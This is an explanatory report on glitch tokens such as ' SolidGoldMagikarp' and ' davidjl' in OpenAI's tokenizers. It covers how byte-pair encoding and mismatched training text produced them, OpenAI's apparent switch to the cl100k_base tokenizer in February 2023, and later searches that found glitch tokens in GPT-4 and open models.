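# OpenAI's fixes for glitch tokens and their persistence in later tokenizers

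## What were the original glitch tokens, and what caused them?

Glitch tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that make the model behave abnormally, most often by leaving it unable to repeat them. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found it in January 2023 while working at SERI-MATS, a research programme in AI alignment. Their first post on the subject, published on 5 February (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), described more than a hundred such strings, which disrupted OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and its chatbot ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". The fault originated in the way OpenAI converted text into numbers for these models.

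### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or longer strings, and gives each one a number. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. According to the documentation of *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer library, a token averages about four bytes of text, and a word like "encoding" will often be split into "encod" and "ing". The full list of tokens is the tokenizer's vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, called r50k_base. A space before a word is usually part of the token. " SolidGoldMagikarp" with its leading space is a single token, but without the space it is split into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp".

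The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers it looks up by the token's number. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The entries start out random, and training adjusts them as the token appears in the training text. Tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar embeddings, so researchers treat embeddings as points in a space and measure the distances between them. The model doesn't receive a token's letters directly, so if training has barely changed a token's embedding, the model has very little other information about that token.

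### How byte-pair encoding fills a vocabulary

These vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). BPE starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It then repeats the count and merge for a fixed number of merges.

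Their demonstration uses a tiny sample in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Leaving out the marker they put at the end of each word, and settling ties in favour of the pair counted first, the merges run as follows:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | "newest" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | n e w es t |
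| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | n e w est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | n e w est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | n e w est |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne | ne w est |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new | new est |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest | newest |

After seven merges, "newest" is one token, while the rarer "widest" is still split into several. Merging depends on frequency, not meaning, so any string that recurs often enough in the sample gets its own token, whether it is an English word or a line of website code.

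As a side effect of merging, four of the seven new tokens in the table ("es", "lo", "ne" and "new") no longer occur by themselves anywhere in the sample, because every occurrence is now part of a longer token. They still stay in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this in their own data, where "safeguar" was left over once every instance had become part of "safeguard". They encountered no such leftovers at test time, and in practice they kept infrequent pieces out of their network's vocabulary. Standard BPE has no such step. *Pruned BPE* (2026) explains that every token a merge creates goes into the final vocabulary.

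GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible bytes and adds 50,000 merged tokens and one end-of-text marker, for a total of 50,257. Some merged tokens are fragments that rarely appear on their own because later merges absorbed them into longer tokens. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a forum post of September 2024, counted tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. The token " practitioners" occurs there 14,646 times and " practitioner" 9,942 times, but the fragment " practition" occurs only 13 times, mostly in misspellings. Another Reddit username, " TheNitromeFan", left a similar fragment. Tokens are numbered in the order of their creation, and " TheNitrome" is number 42,089, while the full name is 42,090. The tokenizer can output the fragment only where a text has " TheNitrome" without "Fan" after it, which almost never happens.

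### Two bodies of text

A leftover fragment would be rare even if the tokenizer and the model had been trained on the same text. That cannot explain why the full username " TheNitromeFan" caused trouble, because it must have been common in the tokenizer's sample to get a token.

TheNitromeFan was a regular on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. By early 2023 they had been counting for almost a decade and had nearly reached five million. In Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, Watkins says that six of the faulty tokens were names from the top ten of the forum's leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison reports that davidjl123 led an old version of that leaderboard, with 163,477 posts. The vocabulary contains " davidjl" without the digits. This fits the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*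 (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which describes blocking merges between different kinds of character, with an exception for spaces.

The order of the merges roughly shows how common these names were. BPE always merges the most frequent pair first, and " TheNitromeFan" comes before " fundamentalist", which is number 42,277. So the username was at least as frequent in the tokenizer's sample as an ordinary English word, although it never occurs in OpenWebText.

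The accepted explanation is that OpenAI built the tokenizer on one body of text and trained the models on another. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed this in their first post, and Rumbelow told Vice that the tokenizer's sample was quite raw, with a lot of "weird Reddit stuff" and the inner workings of websites, while the training text was much more curated. Radford and colleagues' description of the training text fits this explanation. They trained GPT-2 on WebText, about eight million documents taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to. WebText would therefore include articles people shared on Reddit but very little of the conversation there, so the usernames on r/counting posts would mostly be missing.

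The contents of the tokenizer's sample are inferred from the tokens, and others have guessed differently. The user behind TheNitromeFan suspected an old database of r/counting members, and a commenter on the first post pointed to a file on GitHub. OpenAI did not respond to Vice. But the token counts are hard to explain unless the tokenizer's sample differed from the model's training data. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internals of language models, noted under the first post that 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary never occur in OpenWebText. Others are very rare, such as " petertodd", the online name of a Bitcoin developer, which occurs 29 times. OpenAI need not have filtered these strings out on purpose, because being rare in the training data would be enough to cause the fault. Later tests on models with public training data support this link.

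*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces how training affects rare tokens on the input and output sides of a model. On the input side, a token's embedding learns only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise its numbers stay near their starting values, or steadily shrink towards zero if the developer uses weight decay. The model misreads a prompt containing the token because it has not learned to interpret that embedding. On the output side, the token's numbers do change. Each training step lowers the probability of tokens that were not the right continuation, so the model learns almost never to produce a token that is never right, which explains why it fails to repeat one. GPT-2 uses the same set of numbers for input and output, so the two effects mix; Nanda believed that GPT-3 uses separate sets.

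### How Rumbelow and Watkins found them

The two researchers found the faulty tokens by accident while developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. As part of this work, they sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an independent open model with the same vocabulary, into clusters. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they had nothing to do with the clusters.

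Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of these tokens lay closest to the centre of all 50,257 token embeddings, after first guessing wrongly that they had the smallest embeddings. In GPT-J the average token is about 1.0 from that centre and " SolidGoldMagikarp" about 0.06, as one would expect if training had barely changed its embedding. But their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), reports that in the largest GPT-2 the same tokens tend to lie as far from the centre as possible. They suggested that the two models may have started from different random values. A token's distance from the centre was useful for finding likely glitch tokens, but confirming them required testing how the model behaved.

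OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens by asking davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, to repeat each one. They used twelve slightly different wordings, such as "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?" The model repeated all but a few thousand tokens without trouble. They then gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of fifty and asked it to repeat each list, which left 374 problem tokens.

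Rumbelow and Watkins judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group consists largely of word fragments such as "safeguar". ChatGPT completed "bsite" to "website" and "ignty" to "sovereignty", and with some coaxing it could produce the fragment, but not in isolation. The 133 "truly weird" tokens make up about a quarter of one per cent of the vocabulary. Besides usernames, they include pieces of web-shop code ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline"), names from computer games and invisible control characters. Rumbelow and Watkins called their definition "somewhat fuzzy" and soon extended the list to 141, so 133 is best read as a count of the clear cases they had found by then.

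A smaller experiment in the follow-up rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the models could not handle unfamiliar strings. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models examples of strings paired with exact copies, then gave them a new string to copy.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 18 correct | 82 correct | 89 correct |
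| GPT-2, largest | 43 correct | 98 correct | 94 correct |
| GPT-J | 17 correct | 100 correct | 100 correct |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string but failed to copy four out of five glitch tokens. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several short tokens, each well trained. Vice saw the same contrast in ChatGPT, which correctly repeated the similar string "TheNitroFan" but not the glitch token "TheNitromeFan".

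### What ChatGPT did, and what the older model did

For a handful of tokens, ChatGPT substituted another word and responded as if the user had typed it. Rumbelow and Watkins recorded it replacing " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", " guiActiveUn" with " reception" and " TheNitromeFan" with "182". When Vice asked who TheNitromeFan was, ChatGPT replied that "182" was a number and not a person. The substitutes were fairly consistent but sometimes changed. Futurism's *Forbidden Phrases* reported "disperse" instead of "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the output for " Smartstocks" changed from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks.

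With most of the tokens, ChatGPT only wrote an opening quotation mark and stopped. Watkins thought this was consistent with the model producing its end-of-text marker in place of the string. Some of the longer tokens contain others, as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" contains "InstoreAndOnline". With these, ChatGPT sometimes wrote the first part of the string and stopped at the first piece it could not produce.

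Small changes to a prompt could make the fault disappear because they changed the tokens. Directly after a quotation mark, "rawdownload" is a single, faulty token. After a space, the tokenizer splits it into " raw" and "download", which are both ordinary tokens, and ChatGPT repeated the string correctly.

The insults that made the story famous came from davinci-instruct-beta. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model replied "You're a jerk". It evaded other requests with replies such as "I can't hear you", and it spelled out long strings of unrelated letters. The researchers estimated that about 15% of its answers in these tests contained the string " newcom", for no reason they could find. Its answers also varied at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token and should give the same output every time. Vice attributed all of this behavior, including the insults,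 to ChatGPT, and Futurism repeated the claim, but the examples of insults in the original post are all from the older davinci-instruct-beta.

Poor training explains why both systems failed on these tokens much better than it explains their specific outputs. It doesn't explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute" rather than another word, and Rumbelow told Vice that it "doesn't really fully explain the extent of the weirdness". By 14 February, nine days after the disclosure, ChatGPT had stopped producing anomalous outputs for almost all of the listed tokens, but davinci-instruct-beta's behavior had not changed.

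## What did OpenAI change in February 2023, and was it a fix?

The most likely explanation for ChatGPT's recovery is that OpenAI replaced the model behind it with a faster one that used a different tokenizer. OpenAI never confirmed this and seems to have planned the replacement for other reasons. The evidence is a few dated notices, OpenAI's public tokenizer library and some user tests.

### The week of the change

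The fault was still there about three days after the disclosure, when reporters at Vice reproduced it. Their article quotes a tweet Watkins had posted "Wednesday morning", which would be 8 February. On 14 February, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their post that ChatGPT "appears to have been patched". They could still get very strange behavior from GPT-3 models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models directly. ChatGPT must therefore have changed between about 8 and 14 February.

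OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a running page that still includes the early entries, list two changes to ChatGPT's models in that period. On 9 February, OpenAI began letting subscribers to its paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, choose between the standard model and "Turbo", an early version built for speed. On 13 February, the day before the discoverers' note, it made Turbo the default for Plus users and updated the model on the free plan "in order to serve more users". It kept the previous version available to Plus users under the name Legacy until 10 May.

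The stated reasons were speed, capacity and user feedback. No entry from December 2022 to May 2023 mentions glitch tokens or a new tokenizer. OpenAI has made no known public statement about what it did, though it has explained other odd behavior. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced a day of nonsensical answers to a bug in the step where the model picks its next token. In 2026 the company published an account of ChatGPT's tendency to bring up goblins, as reported in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

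"Patched" was the discoverers' interpretation of what they saw. They had already complained that ChatGPT was "changing daily, and in a rather opaque way". Its response to " Smartstocks", for instance, had changed twice before they published anything. A change in ChatGPT's output doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was responding to the disclosure.

### From one token to five

The forum post *SmartyHeaderCode*, written a couple of months after the disclosure, explains why a new tokenizer would cure most of the old glitch tokens. In r50k_base, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single, barely trained token, number 43,453. In cl100k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the same string becomes five tokens:

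" Solid" + "Gold" + "Mag" + "ik" + "arp"

A BPE tokenizer splits text by applying its learned merges in the order it learned them until none applies. The merges in cl100k_base never join these five pieces, so they stay separate. Each piece is common in other text, so its embedding is well trained. The model reads the username as it would any unfamiliar name and repeats it by writing five tokens it has often written before. The new model has no token for the whole string, so it doesn't use the old embedding.

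OpenAI could not have achieved this by attaching the new tokenizer to the old model. Both tokenizers cut the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into the same six pieces, but they number most of the pieces differently:

| Piece | Number in r50k_base | Number in cl100k_base |
|---|---|---|
| "t" | 83 | 83 |
| "ik" | 1,134 | 1,609 |
| "token" | 30,001 | 5,963 |
| " is" | 318 | 374 |
| " great" | 1,049 | 2,294 |
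| "!" | 0 | 0 |

*How to count tokens with tiktoken* (Sanders, 2022), a notebook OpenAI published for developers, gives the cl100k_base numbers. The older numbers are in a copy of the notebook's first version, *adds tiktoken example*. A model trained on the old numbers would look up the wrong embeddings for " is", " great" and most other words. It would also have no embeddings for the upper half of the new vocabulary, which is about twice as large as the old one. Moving to cl100k_base therefore requires a new model, or at least heavy retraining of an old one. Turbo was available to some users four days after the disclosure, so the move is unlikely to have been an emergency repair.

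### Four possible fixes

OpenAI had at least three other ways to stop the strange outputs, and each would have left different traces.

OpenAI could have put a filter in front of the model to block or rewrite known bad strings. This is quick, but it leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged, so any faulty string the filter doesn't cover would still cause trouble. A filtered string would also produce a refusal or an altered prompt, whereas a model without the fault would repeat the string when asked.

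OpenAI could also have trained the model to repeat each faulty token correctly. This would move the token's embedding away from its starting values and teach the model that the token is sometimes the correct output. But copying teaches a model very little about meaning, so it might learn to repeat " petertodd" without connecting the string with a Bitcoin developer.

Deleting merges from the old tokenizer would have been more elegant, but it could not have removed every glitch token. Without the merge that creates " SolidGoldMagikarp", the tokenizer would output smaller pieces, and the other tokens would keep their numbers, so the model would need no retraining. However, the smaller pieces can be faulty too. One of them would probably be "GoldMagikarp", which is also on Rumbelow and Watkins' list. The string "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" contains four other listed tokens ("rawdownload",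 "cloneembedreportprint", "embedreportprint" and "reportprint"), so OpenAI would have had to delete the whole chain of merges. Of the 141 strings on the list, 24 are invisible control characters among the 256 single bytes the tokenizer starts from, so they have no merge to delete.

The remaining option was a different model with a different tokenizer.

| Fix | What happens to the old model | What happens to faulty tokens nobody has listed | What happens to " davidjl" |
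|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the input | Unchanged | Still faulty | Blocked or rewritten |
| Train the model to repeat the strings | Partly retrained | Mostly still faulty | Repeated correctly |
| Delete merges | Unchanged, with some embeddings no longer used | Still faulty | Split into smaller tokens |
| New model and tokenizer | Replaced | Gone, unless the new vocabulary also contains them | Depends on the new vocabulary |

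Deleting merges, filtering and training all require a list of glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins had just published one that included " davidjl".

### Which fix fits the evidence?

The string " davidjl" is still a single token in cl100k_base, and *SmartyHeaderCode* reports that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble with it. If OpenAI had been working through the published list, it would hardly have missed this token, especially as Watkins had also named it in the tweet that Vice quoted. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't repair tokens one by one. It isn't conclusive, because the tests in *SmartyHeaderCode* date from about two months after the change, and OpenAI could have run a temporary filter in February and dropped it later.

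A new model explains why " davidjl" survived, and there is no need to assume that OpenAI overlooked it or even checked the list of glitch tokens. Most of the old strings didn't get a token in the new vocabulary, but " davidjl" happened to get one again.

This explanation requires that the model OpenAI made the default on 13 February used cl100k_base. In March 2023 OpenAI released its chat model to outside developers as gpt-3.5-turbo. Its announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, describes it as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". The developers' notebook gives its tokenizer as cl100k_base, and a later revision of *How to count tokens with tiktoken* lists "ChatGPT models" in the row for cl100k_base. Sanders also used cl100k_base to calculate the token count for a set of sample messages and got 127, the same number OpenAI's service reported for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301,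 the version released with the announcement. The match is only modest support, since the calculation includes a fixed allowance per message that was set for that version. In June 2023 Willison also described cl100k_base as the tokenizer of the gpt-3.5-turbo model in ChatGPT.

That leaves a gap of about two weeks between the switch and the announcement. February's Turbo was probably an early gpt-3.5-turbo with the same tokenizer, since the two share a name, but OpenAI never said so. The case is weaker for the free plan, because OpenAI didn't say in its February notice that free users received Turbo. If they didn't, some other change must explain any recovery there.

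Cost alone would have justified the switch. OpenAI priced gpt-3.5-turbo at a tenth of its existing GPT-3.5 models, and reported that it had cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December. Those savings took months of work, most of which must have come before the disclosure.

### When did cl100k_base appear?

The new tokenizer, cl100k_base, was older than the disclosure, though its exact date has to be inferred. The first version of OpenAI's notebook *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) lists it for only one model, text-embedding-ada-002, which converts passages into lists of numbers for use in search. The date on the current page, 16 December 2022, doesn't prove when the listing appeared, because OpenAI has kept revising the page, which now covers GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first version contains the phrase "as of January 2023", so the surviving listing is probably from that month.

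OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022) announced text-embedding-ada-002 on 15 December 2022, and a package registry lists 14 December as the creation date of OpenAI's tokenizer library. The announcement doesn't name the tokenizer, but OpenAI must have had it before training began, because changing it afterwards would have meant retraining the model. If the notebook lists the right tokenizer, cl100k_base existed by mid-December, more than seven weeks before the disclosure and before Rumbelow and Watkins had found the tokens.

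OpenAI therefore did not create cl100k_base in response to their post. The vocabulary suggests other aims. Hacker News user joelburget counted 1,110 tokens made only of digits, one for each string of one, two or three digits, and called this a huge improvement on the "huge mess" in GPT-2's tokenizer. The new vocabulary also has special tokens for filling in the middle of a text. In the notebook's examples, a Japanese birthday greeting takes 14 tokens in r50k_base and 9 in cl100k_base, and shorter sequences make a model cheaper to run. None of these features would be needed to remove glitch tokens, although OpenAI could have known about the problem privately.

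Given the early date, it is unclear whether the disclosure affected the timing of the switch. The story was spreading in the press that week, and *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find* (Felton, 2023) covered it on 9 February, the day OpenAI began to offer Turbo. OpenAI may have noticed that the new model handled the strings properly and brought the change forward. No public evidence supports this, and the company's stated reasons are enough to explain the change.

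### The Legacy model

Legacy, the model Plus users had before the switch, offers another test of whether OpenAI repaired that model or only replaced it. A repair should have removed the faults from Legacy too, while a replacement should have left Legacy with its old vocabulary and faults.

*SmartyHeaderCode* only raises the possibility that Legacy used r50k_base. A commenter under the post thought it "very likely" that Legacy used a variant of p50k_base, a slightly extended version of the old tokenizer. The highest token number the commenter could find was 50,280, which fits p50k_base because its 50,281 tokens are numbered from 0, whereas cl100k_base runs to about 100,000. For ordinary text, p50k_base usually gives the same tokens as r50k_base, so a model that used it would have inherited most of the original glitch tokens.

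This is one user's report, and it only shows the size of the vocabulary. Deleting merges would have left the highest token number unchanged, so OpenAI could still have made that kind of repair. The commenter also found that Legacy's answers were sometimes "not very" glitchy, while the title ChatGPT generated for the conversation was glitchy. A separate model may have written the titles. At most, the Legacy evidence suggests that OpenAI had not moved the old model to the new tokenizer.

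The February change helped users of the default model, whatever OpenAI intended, because they could now ask about TheNitromeFan without getting "182". But Watkins had told Vice before the change that a patch would not address the root of the problem. If the root was the mismatch between the tokenizer's sample and the training text, a new vocabulary would not help unless OpenAI also removed that mismatch. The survival of " davidjl" suggests that OpenAI had not completely removed it.

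### The older models

The GPT-3 models in the Playground kept failing because they still used r50k_base or p50k_base and their original embeddings. OpenAI never announced a repair for them. Fixing individual tokens would have taken extra work on models that were about to become obsolete, and changing the tokenizer would have required retraining them.

OpenAI withdrew them instead, starting with Legacy. On 3 May 2023, it told users that they could continue their old Legacy conversations after 10 May, but that the default model would answer any new messages. In July 2023, it announced that it would retire its older GPT-3 models, including davinci-instruct-beta, which had produced the insults. It shut them down on 4 January 2024.

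OpenAI cannot recall GPT-2 because it released the model for anyone to download. Downloaded copies still have the original vocabulary, including the glitch tokens.

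## Which glitch tokens turned up in cl100k_base?

By May 2023, three months after the switch, two people had found 52 glitch tokens in cl100k_base, mostly fragments of program code. Automated searches in 2024 raised the count to hundreds or thousands, depending on how the searchers defined a glitch. OpenAI has since retired the models tested in these searches, but by then other companies had built models on the same vocabulary that inherited many of the same faults.

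### Two searches by hand

Rumbelow and Watkins had started their search with the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which anyone can download. OpenAI published the cl100k_base vocabulary but not the embeddings of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the first people to look for new glitch tokens had to test candidates by prompting ChatGPT.

In *SmartyHeaderCode*, Adam Yedidia tested tokens 98,000 to 99,999, because tokens late in a vocabulary tend to be longer and rarer. He kept only those made of letters and spaces, because a model might fail to repeat a string full of quotation marks and brackets if it mistook where the string ended. He prompted the model either to repeat a token or to spell it with hyphens between the letters.

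Three tokens were unspeakable, meaning the model could not repeat them: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". GPT-4 mostly behaved as if they were missing from the prompt, while GPT-3.5 tended to make something up. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo repeated "SmartyHeaderCode" as "AndHashCode". Many other programming terms, such as "edTextBox", caused trouble only when the model had to spell them. Word endings such as "ournemouth" caused even less trouble, and the models tended to spell the whole word instead.

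Martin Fell's *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens* (2023) covered a much larger range, from 70,000 to 97,999. Fell chose it partly because " petertodd" had been about three quarters of the way through the old vocabulary. A script wrote prompts asking ChatGPT to repeat 200 tokens at a time, each on its own line so that the tokenizer would not combine neighbours. With longer lists, ChatGPT was more likely to refuse or produce unrelated words. A second script picked out the tokens missing from the reply. Fell then asked ChatGPT to repeat each missing token in two separate conversations, and to spell and explain it. Fell used separate conversations because ordinary tokens could start to cause errors in a conversation that already contained several glitch tokens.

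Fell listed 38 unspeakable tokens. ChatGPT often answered with a blank message, or stopped where the token should have appeared. Four of the 38 were borderline because GPT-3.5-turbo could repeat them at temperature 0 in OpenAI's Playground. Fell put another 11 tokens in a separate "polysemantic" group because ChatGPT seemed to read them as a different word each time. The most erratic was " ForCanBeConverted", which got ten different replies to ten identical requests at temperature 0. The group also included "ablytyped". When a commenter asked ChatGPT to copy "LukeSkywalkerisablytyped", it wrote "LukeSkywalkerisPlainOldData".

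### Why so much program code?

Most of these strings are programmers' names for functions, variables or error messages. A commenter under Yedidia's post traced "SmartyHeaderCode" to Smarty, a template system for the web language PHP. " ForCanBeConvertedToForeach" is the name of a warning in ReSharper, a tool that checks C# code. Such names recur in many files, often because a program generated the files or somebody copied them, so BPE can easily turn them into single tokens.

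Two sets of three tokens have consecutive numbers. One is "useRal" (89,471), "useRalative" (89,472) and "useRalativeImagePath" (89,473). Fell did not know why the tokenizer had created them, but they look like the intermediate pieces that BPE produces as it builds a long string. The misspelling "Ralative" suggests that one programmer's typo spread through many copies of the same code.

Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens (tokens the model had rarely or never seen in training) in StarCoder2, a family of open models for code, to a single document. It repeated a very long variable name to show how long Java allows them to be. They could trace the tokens because the text sample used to build StarCoder2's tokenizer is public. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same check for cl100k_base, because its sample is not public.

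### How " davidjl" survived

Most of the old glitch tokens disappeared because the new tokenizer splits them into common pieces, but " davidjl" is a single token in both vocabularies. The number often given for it, 23,282, is from the old vocabulary. Willison (2023) gives it in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, next to examples of GPT-4 misreading the token, but looked it up with a tool that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Rumbelow and Watkins' first post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, gives the same number. In cl100k_base, the token's number must be between 98,000 and 99,999, because Yedidia found it in that range.

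BPE numbers tokens roughly in order of frequency, so the two numbers may explain why this username survived when the others did not. In the old vocabulary, " davidjl" had a much lower number than " TheNitromeFan" (42,090) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43,453), as one would expect for the most prolific poster on the old r/counting leaderboard. In the new one, it is among the last few thousand tokens. If r/counting made up a smaller share of the new sample, the rarer usernames would have been too infrequent to become tokens, while " davidjl" was still just frequent enough. This is only an inference from the numbering, because OpenAI has not published the sample.

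In June 2023, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside (2023) posted four exchanges in which GPT-4 misread the string " davidjl". When asked to repeat it, GPT-4 wrote "jndl". It counted four letters in the username, which it gave as "jdnl". When asked whether "jdl" and " davidjl" were identical, it compared "jdl" with "jspb". It answered a general question about the string by asking whether the user meant the Jewish Defense League or "Java Development Language".

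Goodside pointed out that GPT-4 could write the name but not read it. If a user supplied the name in two or more parts, GPT-4 could join them correctly. The fault occurred only with the leading space. Most of GPT-4's wrong readings contain the letters j, d and l, so it may have learned a little about the token's spelling.

### Finding glitch tokens through other companies' models

Fell's results suggested that many more glitch tokens remained below number 70,000, but testing tens of thousands of tokens by hand is slow. Land and Bartolo couldn't inspect the embeddings of OpenAI's closed models, so they used models with public embeddings from several companies that had reused cl100k_base, sometimes with additions. A token that was rare in those companies' training text was probably rare in OpenAI's too.

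Their method starts from the size of each token's input embedding. For an embedding with entries x₁ to xₙ, the norm, or length, is

√(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

Rare tokens usually end up with embeddings that have a small norm, or length. An embedding of (0.03, 0.04), for example, has norm 0.05, compared with 1 for (0.6, 0.8). For models like these, which have separate input and output embeddings, Land and Bartolo ranked all tokens by norm and took the lowest 2% as candidates. They left out tokens that the tokenizer can never produce and those that contain only part of a character.

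A small norm doesn't prove that a token causes trouble, so they tested each candidate with three prompts that make repetition almost certain for a normal token. One shows nineteen identical pairs of input and output and then a twentieth input. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the highest probability the model gave it across the three prompts was below 1%.

To check the shortcut, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, an open model with public training data. They found 191 under-trained tokens, compared with 175 when they tested only the lowest 2%.

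| Model | Developer | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 12B | Stability AI | 100,288 | 1,997 | 138 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Alibaba | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | Alibaba | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |

StableLM2 shows the glitch tokens in cl100k_base most clearly because Stability AI barely changed the vocabulary. Meta added about 28,000 tokens and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, added about 50,000. Some of these additions are also faulty, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that never occur in normal text. The Qwen figures are probably too low, since more than two thirds of the candidates failed and more faulty tokens likely sat just above the 2% cut-off.

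" ForCanBeConverted" failed in StableLM2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which three different companies trained. The string is therefore probably rare in most training text, not just in text filtered by OpenAI. A company that reuses a vocabulary without the text sample used to build it is likely to reproduce the mismatch between vocabulary and training data.

Land and Bartolo then tested OpenAI's models with strings from these open models. They asked for help reformatting a list of passwords in Python and told the model to copy each one exactly. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, got many of them wrong. Some wrote different strings and then could not tell them from the originals, and others repeated themselves endlessly.

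### The dollar sign in "$PostalCodesNL"

One of these strings, "$PostalCodesNL", could not have become a token under GPT-2's rules. A BPE tokenizer first splits text into chunks, then merges only within each chunk. GPT-2's tokenizer allows only a space to join the front of a word, while cl100k_base also allows many other single characters, including a dollar sign or a tab. PHP variable names begin with a dollar sign, and under this rule a full name such as "$PostalCodesNL" can be one chunk and therefore one token.

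The tokenizer keeps "$PostalCodesNL" together at the start of a line, but after a space it attaches the dollar sign to the space and produces " $" followed by "PostalCodesNL". Land and Bartolo think this sensitivity to the preceding character made such tokens even rarer in training, because the same variable name would often be tokenized differently. The split doesn't help much, since "PostalCodesNL" is also a token, one of Fell's 11 polysemantic ones.

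Llama 3 inherited both the rule and the vocabulary. In its source code, *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent tokenizer library, uses the same pattern for both. "$PostalCodesNL" is one of the confirmed glitch tokens in Llama 3 70B.

### 478 or 1,827?

Two studies from 2024 tested the whole vocabulary on OpenAI's models and reached very different totals.

Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, looked for tokens that GPT-4 was unsure about. The prompt told GPT-4 to repeat the user's message exactly, and the message was a single token. OpenAI's service can return the five most likely next tokens with their probabilities. For the average token, GPT-4 gave its first choice a probability of 97.85%. Waligóra flagged a token if any of these held:

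- the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, was above 1.0 (the average was 0.07);
- tokens outside the top five had a combined probability above 10%;
- the first choice led the second by less than 50 percentage points.

This flagged 1,621 tokens. Waligóra then asked GPT-4 to repeat each one ten times at temperature 1, ignoring differences in spaces and capitals. It repeated 1,143 of them correctly every time, which left 478 anomalies. Waligóra called 413 of these major, meaning that most of the ten answers were wrong. The other 65 were minor, such as "<decltype" losing its angle bracket. For some tokens, including "erusform" from Fell's list, the service returned no prediction. The whole search took about 20 hours and cost $24.39.

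The anomalies included tokens as early as ".PerformLayout", number 23,618, so Fell was right to expect more below 70,000. However, the first scan would miss any token that GPT-4 confidently misread as the same wrong word every time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found 1,827 glitch tokens shared by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and give its length, and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed any task. The token "hierarchy" could therefore count if GPT-3.5-turbo spelled it "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", and "(String" could count if GPT-4 said it had eight characters instead of seven. These models receive token numbers instead of letters, so they can make such mistakes with well-trained tokens too.

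Punctuation accounts for much of the rest. Of the tokens GPT-4 failed, 47.59% contain no letters, and another 34.81% mix letters with other characters. Yedidia and Fell had both excluded tokens made only of punctuation, because a failure to repeat them is hard to interpret.

| Search | Model | Tokens tested | What counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SmartyHeaderCode* | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Letters-only tokens among 2,000 | Cannot repeat it | 3 |
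| Fell | ChatGPT, free version | Most of 28,000 | Cannot repeat it, or reads it differently each time | 49 |
| Land and Bartolo | StableLM2 12B | 1,997 candidates | Under 1% probability of repeating it | 138 |
| Waligóra | GPT-4 | All | Unsure, then wrong at least once in ten tries | 478 |
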